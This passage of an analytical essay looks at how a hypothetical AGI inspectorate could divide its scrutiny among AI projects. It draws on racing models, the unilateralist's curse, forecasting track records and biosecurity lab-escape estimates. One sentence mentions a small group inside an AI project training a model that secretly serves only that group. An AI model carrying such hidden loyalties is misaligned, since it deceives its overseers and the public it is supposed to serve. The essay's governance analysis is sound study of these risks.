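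A single inspectorate avoids the question of who belongs to the group, because it makes the decisions about all 200 long shots. The question returns when there are many governments. If 40 countries each had five of the long shots, each would see a 0.25% chance that one of its own would succeed, and might reasonably decide that inspections were not worth the money. An international agreement on a few cheap requirements would let them treat the 200 as one group.

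Some writers still defend cut-offs. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) reports that Aven and Seif consider the principle "meaningful and useful" for handling risk in practice. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes known chances, such as a lottery's, from low degrees of belief that reflect ignorance about the world. An argument for rounding down only the second kind would apply to a long-shot project, because its 0.05% chance is mostly a guess about whether its method could ever work.

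That is a reason to distrust the figure, but a poor guess can be too low as well as too high. A cut-off works best for an inspectorate as a rule of thumb for planning visits. The best split of the 1,000 days already leaves out every long shot, and an inspectorate can follow it without treating their risk as zero.

### Farm effluent and shared code

How large a risk looks also depends on how officials group it. Black and Baldwin give the example of thousands of farmers who wash out their milking parlours and let a little effluent run into a river. A regulator that scores each farm separately finds thousands of very low risks, but one that scores the practice as a whole finds "a huge risk". The combined effect can also become serious quite suddenly, once the river receives more effluent than it can tolerate.

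Each farm does a small and fairly predictable amount of harm, so officials can see the damage build up and act before it gets worse. Each long-shot AGI project, by contrast, will probably do no harm through AGI at all, and the one that does may give no warning. An inspectorate would therefore learn much less about start-ups from a long record without an AGI disaster than a regulator learns about farms from sampling the river.

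How the projects are grouped still matters. Suppose 40 of the long shots used the same open-source training code. Their combined expected harm would be 0.1 units, the same as a leading developer's. If a flaw in that code accounted for a fifth of this harm, its share would be 0.02 units, as much as a middling project's. Spending a few weeks fixing the code could then be well worth it, but an inspectorate that listed its work only by company might overlook the flaw.

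Grouping projects can also mislead, because almost any activity looks dangerous if officials put enough projects under one heading. Black and Baldwin report that divisions within an agency may talk up their own risks to attract resources. They also found the opposite problem, where an agency limits the number of risks it classes as "high" to what it can manage. It therefore makes sense to group projects by something that one measure can change, such as shared code, a common cloud supplier or a habit of publishing models, rather than under a heading such as "AI start-ups", which gives inspectors little to act on.

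### Racing to be first

So far each project's danger has been independent of how many others there are. In practice, competition may make all of them more careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which the model draws at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

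score = c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each such win is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cost is a greater risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

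s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own recklessness.

The results change when teams know more. Here are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 1), two teams | μ = 1, five teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 5), two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
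|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, sometimes by a lot. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

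In this model, a race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, which is a problem for regulators who want companies to report their progress. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. An inspectorate that published each developer's latest results could make a race more dangerous, so it has a reason to keep some findings confidential. But the table shows that when skill matters little and enmity is moderate, teams that know everybody's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues have more confidence in reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, building trust or merging projects.

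The model has no long shots, because every team draws its capability from the same range. Adding 200 five-person start-ups would hardly change how OpenAI and Anthropic behave unless they saw the start-ups as serious competition. The model offers some support for the portfolio's assumption that small projects are more careless. When teams know only their own capability, the less capable a team is, the fewer precautions it takes. The weakest teams lose the race in the model, but in reality one might get lucky and win.

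### The most optimistic team decides

Having more projects can be dangerous even if none of them are competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step on their own. Each person estimates the step's value and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful, one overly optimistic person is enough to make it happen. The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits there but had not.

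If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking that the step is good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as for the long shots, except that p is now the chance of a mistake in judgement. In their example, the step's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of getting the sign wrong, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

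Suppose all 200 long-shot teams have found the same method for building AGI and are deciding whether to publish it. Suppose also that the true value of publishing is −3, which is so harmful that any one team would have only a 0.13% chance of thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one team would publish is 0.7% if five teams know the method and 24% if all 200 do. This again assumes that the teams judge independently. Teams that read the same arguments would often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower.

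Even if inspectors found that the founders of every one of these companies were sincere and public-spirited, the risk would still be 24%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning, demand stronger evidence before they act alone, or defer to existing laws or a majority vote. The evidence they need rises quickly with the size of the group. In another of their examples, where the true value is uncertain, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. A small company can't easily follow this advice if it doesn't know who else has made the discovery. An inspectorate could help by giving teams a confidential place to ask before they publish.

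Deferring to the majority has costs too. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks have often brought progress, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. They suspect that people remember such successes more easily than the failures. Still, a rule requiring AI researchers to consult their peers before publishing a dangerous method should leave them free to report that their employer is hiding one.

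### Rivals as inspectors

There is also a case for having several projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a plan to merge the West's AGI projects or close all but the leading one. A single project would face less pressure to rush and might be easier to protect from thieves, but it would attract more determined thieves and could prompt China to speed up its own work.

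But a single project would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose malpractice. Competing companies can examine one another's systems, and may publish safety research to look more responsible. Competition also makes it harder for a small group inside one project to train an AI that secretly serves only that group. Forethought considers the overall balance very unclear, but its best guess is that merging projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

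The chances that rivals will notice a problem add up in the same way as the dangers. If each of four competitors had an independent 30% chance of noticing that a leading developer was hiding a serious problem, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would notice. A five-person start-up is much less likely to notice. If each of the 200 long shots had a 0.1% chance, they would raise the figure only to 80%. Forethought's argument is therefore a good reason to keep several strong developers but a much weaker reason to keep the long shots, and the strong developers have no particular reason to watch the long shots.

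## How well experts predict which projects will succeed

The illustrative portfolio lists each project's chance of success, but real inspectors would have to ask experts to estimate it. Experts can often tell promising projects from hopeless ones. Their percentage estimates are much less reliable, and an estimate as small as 0.05% is almost impossible to check.

### The largest projects of 2020, six years later

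Anyone who followed Fitzgerald and colleagues' suggestion to focus on the larger AGI projects was in effect forecasting which would succeed, though Fitzgerald and colleagues made no such forecast themselves. Two of the four largest, OpenAI and DeepMind, are now leading developers. The other two, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, have closed without building AGI. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the Human Brain Project took ten years, around 500 scientists and some €600 million. It ended in September 2023. Blue Brain ran from 2005 to the end of 2024. EPFL, its host university, says in *Blue Brain Project* that the mission is complete because the team had developed the main algorithms for building digital copies of the brain.

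Size predicted success better than chance. A random draw of four of the 72 projects would have had a one in 426 chance of including both OpenAI and DeepMind. But the ranking didn't take much foresight, because both were already famous in 2020 and the census judged size partly by what a project had achieved.

A list fixed in 2020 would also have missed Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023. Inspectors who followed money and senior researchers would have noticed these companies much sooner than inspectors who relied on the old list. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI, and a Chinese hedge fund funded DeepSeek.

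Many of the smaller projects did not last. Of the 70 projects known to be active in 2017, 13 had stopped by 2020. Most of these showed no further activity, one after its leader left and another after its leaders retired. Microsoft bought and dissolved one other project. None of the small independent projects on the 2020 list has since become a leading developer.

This record is too short to give precise estimates. Two hits out of four are consistent with a true hit rate between 7% and 93%. None of the 53 projects in the two smallest size bands has produced AGI, which suggests only that each one's chance over those six years was below about 6%. Overseers would need to see about 6,000 projects fail with no successes to show in the same way that the chance is below 0.05%.

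### Betting on the leader

On January 3, 2025, betting prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied an 83% chance that Google's Gemini would top a popular chatbot leaderboard at the end of that month (Mousterou, 2025). The implied chance was 13% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 2% for all the companies not listed separately, including DeepSeek, combined.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20. A week later, alarm about it cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in one day. Google still led the leaderboard at the end of the month, so the odds, which had favoured it, look reasonable. But they gave no sign that an outsider was about to come close. An inspector worried about a careless developer needs to know who is catching up as well as who will be first.

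Bettors also did fairly well over a full year. In early January 2025, Polymarket's odds for which company would have the top model at the end of the year were Google 36%, OpenAI 33%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 10%, according to the Manifold market *What organization will top the LLM…* (2025). By late in the year Google's odds had reached 99.9%, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025*. An even split among the nine companies in that market would have given Google 11%, about a third of what the bettors gave it. But this was one event, and the bettors had given OpenAI nearly the same chance as Google.

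The favourite can also depend on the question's wording. In Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025*, OpenAI at one point had 32% and Google 17%. The question's creator was to pick the winner by personal judgement, so bettors were partly forecasting one person's opinion.

No one can yet score the markets on who will build AGI first. In late 2025, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 35% chance, OpenAI 22% and Anthropic 18%, according to a panel beside Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*. A later version with 78 forecasters, beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, gave Anthropic 26%, putting it ahead of OpenAI. Projects not listed separately shared 10.5%. The illustrative portfolio gives outsiders a higher chance. If somebody builds AGI, it implies about a 12% chance that a long shot was first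 and a 24% chance that a middling project was.

Forecasting crowds disagree most, in relative terms, about the smallest probabilities. In MaxR's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI…*, 92 forecasters put the probability that a university team would develop the first AGI at 4%. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI* gave 0.7% to a category that combined universities with independent researchers and non-profits. Few bettors have a reason to correct such a figure, because their money could be tied up until the end of 2029 for a small profit.

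### Forecasts of the whole field

Researchers have tested forecasts of AI progress much more thoroughly than forecasts about single projects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

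The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the 38 of 172 questions whose answers had become known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the 169 participants had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
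|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate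 than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

Since 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first long report, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Surveying more experts would average out some of the disagreement but would not reduce each expert's uncertainty.

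Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI strictly, as an AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

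The panel was again too cautious in the short run. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey had closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% that September. He finds that superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts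 somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies best, although they were a little too optimistic.

Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Expectations can also change sharply within months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025 and two months later said he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

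These errors matter less for dividing scrutiny than for deciding how much is needed. Suppose AI advances twice as fast as expected, and every project's chance of success doubles. The inspectors should ask for a bigger budget, but each project's share stays the same under a split by p or by p × H. The best split on the 20-day curve also stays the same, because it depends only on the ratios between the projects' expected harms.

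Progress helps some projects more than others. A leap in language models makes OpenAI more likely to succeed and makes AMI Labs' bet against them look worse. Forecasting which projects will succeed requires judging rival methods, funding and staff, and no one can do that just by extending a line on a graph. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI have mostly been right about technical trends and much less often about politics, economics and culture. Those factors partly determine which companies get money and computers.

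*Long range subjective probability*, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, provides a closer test. It scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Both kinds of event are rare and slow, and some of the questions could not be settled until 2022. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The nuclear result is mildly encouraging, since a government trying to build a bomb, like an AGI project, needs money, scientists and scarce equipment, and most governments never try. But nuclear specialists knew from earlier bombs what a successful project looks like, and no project has yet built AGI.

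### Judging single ventures

The best evidence on predicting which individual projects will succeed comes from outside AI. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) studied several hundred start-ups that had applied to a mentoring service at MIT. Experienced founders, investors and executives read short summaries of the companies and said which ones interested them. In research-heavy fields such as energy and medical devices, the start-ups that attracted more interest were more likely to reach the market. In consumer websites and business software, the experts' interest did not predict which start-ups would do so.

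AGI start-ups are hard to place in this scheme because they do research, but any product they sell is software. Reaching the market is also much easier than building AGI. If the pattern does apply to AGI start-ups, it is a reason to ask people who can judge the technical idea and to give less weight to those who judge how well a company might sell.

Thomas Åstebro studied a Canadian service that evaluates inventions for a fee. Its analysts rated each idea on 37 criteria and gave it an overall grade. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), he found that only about 7% of inventions reached the market. Poor grades predicted failure very well. Of the 411 inventions with the lowest grades, five (1.2%) reached the market, and none of those five succeeded.

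The same analysts were worse at stating probabilities. In *Calibration accuracy of a judgmental process that predicts the commercial success of new product ideas*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) followed 559 ideas and found that the service ranked them accurately, but its forecasts did not match the actual rates of success. The analysts had focused on what made each idea different and paid too little attention to how rarely inventions succeed.

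An AGI inspectorate would probably predict success less accurately than the Canadian service did. The service had seen thousands of inventions, and many earlier ones had already succeeded or failed. Even the inventions it graded lowest reached the market about 24 times as often as a long shot in the portfolio builds AGI.

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2022) tested how well researchers predict the success of their own projects. Researchers were asked about trials they had just registered, and 740 replied with probabilities that the trial would have a positive main result, recruit enough patients and finish on time. The study scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.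 Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

On the main result, the investigators also scored 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. They scored 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on timing, which is much worse, because they were too optimistic. But their forecasts still contained information. Given one trial with a positive result and one without, they had put the higher probability on the positive one about 76% of the time. (Only about a sixth of those asked had replied, so the others may have been better or worse.)

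Founders of AGI projects may likewise be knowledgeable but overconfident, and they also have investors to impress. If one founder predicts a 20% chance of success within three years and another predicts 5%, an inspector has some reason to visit the more confident founder first, but very little reason to treat 20% as an accurate estimate.

### When an estimate is smaller than the chance of a mistake

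A long shot's 0.05% presents a further problem, because the argument behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only if the reasoning is sound. To get the actual probability, one has to include the case where it isn't:

P(success) = P(success if sound) × P(sound) + P(success if flawed) × P(flawed)

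Suppose an expert concludes that a long shot has a 0.05% chance of building AGI. There is a 5% chance that the argument is mistaken, and in that case the project has a 2% chance. Then

0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.1475%

or about 0.15%. The answer is three times the expert's figure, and about two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the expert was wrong. The same correction hardly affects a leading developer. If an estimate of 10% has a 5% chance of being mistaken, and the true chance in that case is 30%, the corrected figure is 11%.

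Ord and colleagues identify three places where an argument can be wrong: the underlying theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. For a long-shot project, the theory might be that AGI needs enormous amounts of compute. The model would describe how the project's compute translates into ability, and the calculation would produce the 0.05% estimate. If these have a 97%, 98.5% and 99.5% chance of being right, the whole argument, which needs all three, has about a 95% chance of being right.

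Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and some errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. A 5% chance of a mistake seems low, if anything, for an argument about a technology nobody has built.

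Uncertainty about the argument behind a very low estimate can raise the estimate much more than lower it. Ord and colleagues point out that when an estimate is extremely low, practically any alternative is higher. That is less obvious for 0.05% than for one in a billion, since a start-up with a hopeless method might have no chance at all. But suppose the argument has a 5% chance of being mistaken. If the project cannot succeed in that case, the corrected estimate falls only to 0.0475%, whereas if it has a 10% chance of success, the estimate rises to about 0.55%.

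The correction is only as good as the guesses that go into it, and they can produce almost any answer.

| Chance that the argument is mistaken | If success is then 0.1% likely | If 2% likely | If 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.55% |
| 20% | 0.06% | 0.44% | 2.04% |

A second argument can help if it does not depend on the same assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being mistaken, both are mistaken only once in 400 cases. If the project has a 2% chance of success in those cases, the estimate of its chance of success comes back down to about 0.055%. But arguments against small AGI projects are rarely so independent, because most of them assume that AGI needs a great deal of compute.

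The portfolio's 0.05% is meant to include an allowance for mistakes, so it needs no further correction. If the inspectors had instead taken it straight from an expert's argument and forgotten the allowance, correcting it would raise each long shot's chance to 0.1475% and the group's expected harm from 0.5 units to about 1.5. On the 20-day curve, the best split would then give each leading developer 54 days, each middling project 21 and each long shot 1.5. The long shots, which got nothing before, would together take 302 of the 1,000 days.

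The chance that at least one of the 200 long shots succeeds also depends on whether the expert's mistakes are related. If the expert might be wrong about each project separately, the chance is about 26%. If all the estimates rest on one assumption that might be wrong, it is about 14%, because the extra successes would come together. In that case, the inspectors may do better to spend 20 days having sceptical researchers attack the assumption than visiting a dozen start-ups, because what they learn would improve all 200 estimates.

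### Dividing time with unreliable estimates

In the portfolio, dividing inspection days by p × H removes more expected harm than dividing them by conditional harm (H) alone, even if the inspectors substantially underestimate the long shots. Suppose they give each long shot a 0.05% chance of success. Using p × H remains better unless the true chance is about ten times higher, or 0.5%, which would give a 63% chance that at least one long shot succeeds. Anyone who believed that should raise the estimates of p and keep using them.

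An equal split among all 225 projects does only slightly better in this test. It beats p × H once the long shots' true chance is about nine times the estimate. The two crowds' figures for universities suggest that errors of that size are possible, but an inspectorate would need some evidence that the long shots had been underestimated. It does have good evidence that OpenAI is closer to AGI than a hobbyist is.

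The case for a flatter split is much better among projects that look alike. Suppose experts give one middling project a 4% chance of success and another 0.25%, when the average for such projects is 1%. If their ratings are mostly noise, the sensible response is to pull both figures towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. One simple version keeps only part of each project's distance from the average, measured in ratios:

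adjusted p = average × (estimate ÷ average)^r

Here r ranges from 0, for ratings that are pure noise, to 1, for perfect ratings. With r at 0.25, the two projects' estimated chances of success become about 1.4% and 0.7%. The difference shrinks from sixteenfold to twofold, so the inspectors would give them much more similar amounts of time.

Inspectors who sort projects into coarse groups ignore the differences within each group. On the 20-day curve, the 20 middling projects get about 34 days each. Suppose the experts say that ten of them are four times as likely to succeed as the other ten. Inspectors who believe this will spend about 47 days on each of the favoured ten and 20 on each of the others. That reduces the harm left in the group by 20% if the difference is real, but increases it by 25% if the difference doesn't exist. The inspectors should therefore act on the distinction only if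 they are more than about 56% confident that it is real. For a supposed sixteenfold difference, they should be more than 68% confident, because acting on a difference that doesn't exist would then do more harm. They should require even more confidence if the experts might also have the order backwards.

The Canadian analysts might have met that standard after years of seeing how inventions turned out. People who rate AGI start-ups probably don't meet it yet, except when comparing a start-up that has an unexpectedly strong result with one that has no working code. The poor record of expert forecasts therefore supports sorting projects into a few broad groups and giving projects in the same group roughly equal time. It does little to justify ignoring the differences between groups.

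With broad groups, a project that just misses the middling group would get no days instead of 34, although the experts could hardly distinguish it from one that just got in. The inspectors could give borderline projects a few days each before deciding whether to give them more. This would waste little time unless set-up takes up all of those days.

### Whether harm is easier to judge

Defenders of conditional harm can say that inspectors at least see the evidence for H, such as whether a team has locked up its models, but it is harder to know how much this reduces the chance of a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer.

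The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, so their forecasting records do not show which group to believe. Someone who is good at predicting next year's AI test scores may have no special insight into what AGI would do.

Harm is also harder to forecast than success. Forecasting whether a project will succeed is an ordinary prediction, but estimating H means predicting what would happen if it did, and estimating the marginal effect of scrutiny means predicting what a visit would change. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year ago the institute found them significantly worse at conditional questions, and nobody has properly tested them on questions of cause and effect.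 The institute's researchers are trying to do so with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

AI forecasters may eventually help an inspectorate that cannot afford many experts, but like human forecasters, they are poor at predicting the progress of AI itself. Alexander notes that this summer the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, not long before OpenAI published its solution.

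As with p, only the relative differences between projects matter for dividing scrutiny. If experts and superforecasters disagree by a factor of eight about the danger of every project's AGI, that doesn't change how scrutiny should be divided. The inspectors need to know whether a long shot's AGI would be five times as dangerous as a leader's, and neither the tournament nor the expert panel covered any such question.

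The 56% test applies equally to H, because the best split depends on p × H, so a fourfold difference in H has the same effect as a fourfold difference in p. An inspector who finds one team's models on an unprotected public server and another's under tight control may well be confident enough to give the first team more time. A founder's dismissive remark about safety in an interview probably doesn't justify that much confidence.

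## How biosecurity decides which research to examine

Overseers of research on dangerous pathogens also have to choose which projects to examine, and they have much better evidence than an AGI inspectorate would. Laboratories have reported accidents for decades, and doctors know what most of the organisms do to people. Yet experts disagree by factors of thousands or even millions about how likely an experiment is to start a pandemic. Most rules classify research by the harm an organism could do and account for probability only roughly.

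### Three estimates from the same accidents

The best-known argument is about bird flu experiments published in 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1 viruses spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The teams wanted to learn how such a virus might start a pandemic naturally. Critics feared that a laboratory worker would catch one of the new viruses and start one. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments of this kind. About 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, seemed to fit the description.

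Both sides used US records for 2004 to 2010. An average of 292 laboratories a year were registered to handle the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins, or 2,044 laboratory-years in total. Eleven people caught infections, four of them in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four containment levels. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that none of the 11 died or infected anyone else.

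In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) divided the four BSL-3 infections by 2,044 laboratory-years to get a 0.2% chance per laboratory-year that a worker becomes infected. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that the infection would spread around the world, which gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of creating a pandemic. They thought such a pandemic could kill up to 1.4 billion people.

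Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, also arrive at 0.2%, but as the chance of an escape. They describe the same four infections as undetected or unreported, and assume that a worker who goes home infected has carried the pathogen out of the laboratory. They put the chance that an escape starts a pandemic at between 1% and 30%.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in 2015 with figures for his own laboratory. None of the 11 infections involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection in 70,000 person-years of work. He divided this by ten to allow for airtight cabinets, extra training and staff who handle animals in pairs. He then cut the result by 65% for vaccination, and cut what remained by 80% for antiviral drugs given after an accident. With ten people using the laboratory,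 this comes to less than one infection in a million years.

To estimate how often an infected worker would pass on the virus, Fouchier began with the critics' estimate of 5% to 60%. He cut it a hundredfold because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, and another hundredfold because a worker in quarantine would meet at most one person instead of about 100. He then halved it because his viruses had adapted to ferrets, not people. By his estimate, a lab infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

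| Source | Event | Chance per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | A worker catches an infection | 0.2% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | The laboratory starts a pandemic | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Klotz and Sylvester | A worker carries an undetected infection outside | 0.2% |
| Fouchier | A worker in his laboratory catches an infection | Below 0.0001% |
| Fouchier | A worker in his laboratory catches an infection and passes it on | Below 0.000000003% |

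The estimates for an infection differ by a factor of at least 2,000. Those in the second and last rows differ by a factor of at least three million, although the event Fouchier estimated should be more common, since an infected worker can pass on a virus without starting a pandemic.

Part of the gap arises because the critics describe an average laboratory and Fouchier describes an unusually careful one, so both could be roughly right about infections. The critics' 0.2% is probably too low for BSL-3 laboratories, because the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at other levels. Fouchier's tenfold reduction for cabinets and training is his own guess, and he multiplies his safeguards together as if they failed independently. However, the drugs and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the accident. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, the virus would be passed on about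 50 times as often as he estimates, or roughly once in 650 million years. In a simulation that Klotz and Sylvester cite, the chance that nobody detects an escape was 5% to 15%.

None of these people was neutral. Fouchier does the research in question and says so, while Lynn Klotz works for an arms-control organisation that wants to stop it. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, an outside assessment that the US government commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that an accident anywhere in such US research would cause a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%, which is still a fiftyfold range. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for more basic research on how to prevent laboratory accidents.

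### From one laboratory to 42

A small yearly risk adds up across laboratories in the same way as the long shots' chances of success. In HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, Klotz and Sylvester warn of an 80% chance that a potential pandemic pathogen will escape from at least one of 42 laboratories within 12.8 years. That implies a rate of about 0.3% per laboratory-year:

1 − 0.997^(42 × 12.8) = 80%

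The answer depends heavily on the rate.

| Chance of an escape per laboratory-year | One laboratory, 12.8 years | 42 laboratories, 12.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3.8% | 80% |
| 0.2%, from the US records | 2.5% | 66% |
| 0.0001%, Fouchier's upper limit for an infection | 0.001% | 0.05% |

The estimated chance of an escape also depends on which laboratories are counted. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu to spread between mammals in 2017. If each had a 0.3% chance of an escape per year, the chance of at least one escape among them in 12.8 years would be 42%.

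An overseer who mostly believed Fouchier would still have reason to worry. Suppose there is a 90% probability that all 42 laboratories are as safe as he says his is, and a 10% probability that the rate is 0.3%. The chance of an escape in 12.8 years is then about 8%, nearly all of it from the second possibility. And 90% is generous, because Fouchier never said that other laboratories were as careful as his. He wanted the research to resume only in laboratories that adopted comparable precautions.

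*Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) makes a similar argument. It applies Fouchier's infection rate to 30 laboratories over ten years and gets a 0.03% chance of an escape. If an escape has a 10% chance of starting a pandemic that kills 140 million people, the expected toll is about 4,200 deaths. But Klotz left out Fouchier's figures for onward transmission. Including them lowers the expected toll to about one death, even if every transmission starts a pandemic.

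Fouchier also pointed out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3% a year, and concluded that the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That is true of a single laboratory, whichever estimate is used. But if 42 laboratories did this work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would give a combined chance of 0.4% to 4% a year. At the upper end, the laboratories would be about as likely as nature to start a pandemic.

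### The Kansas facility

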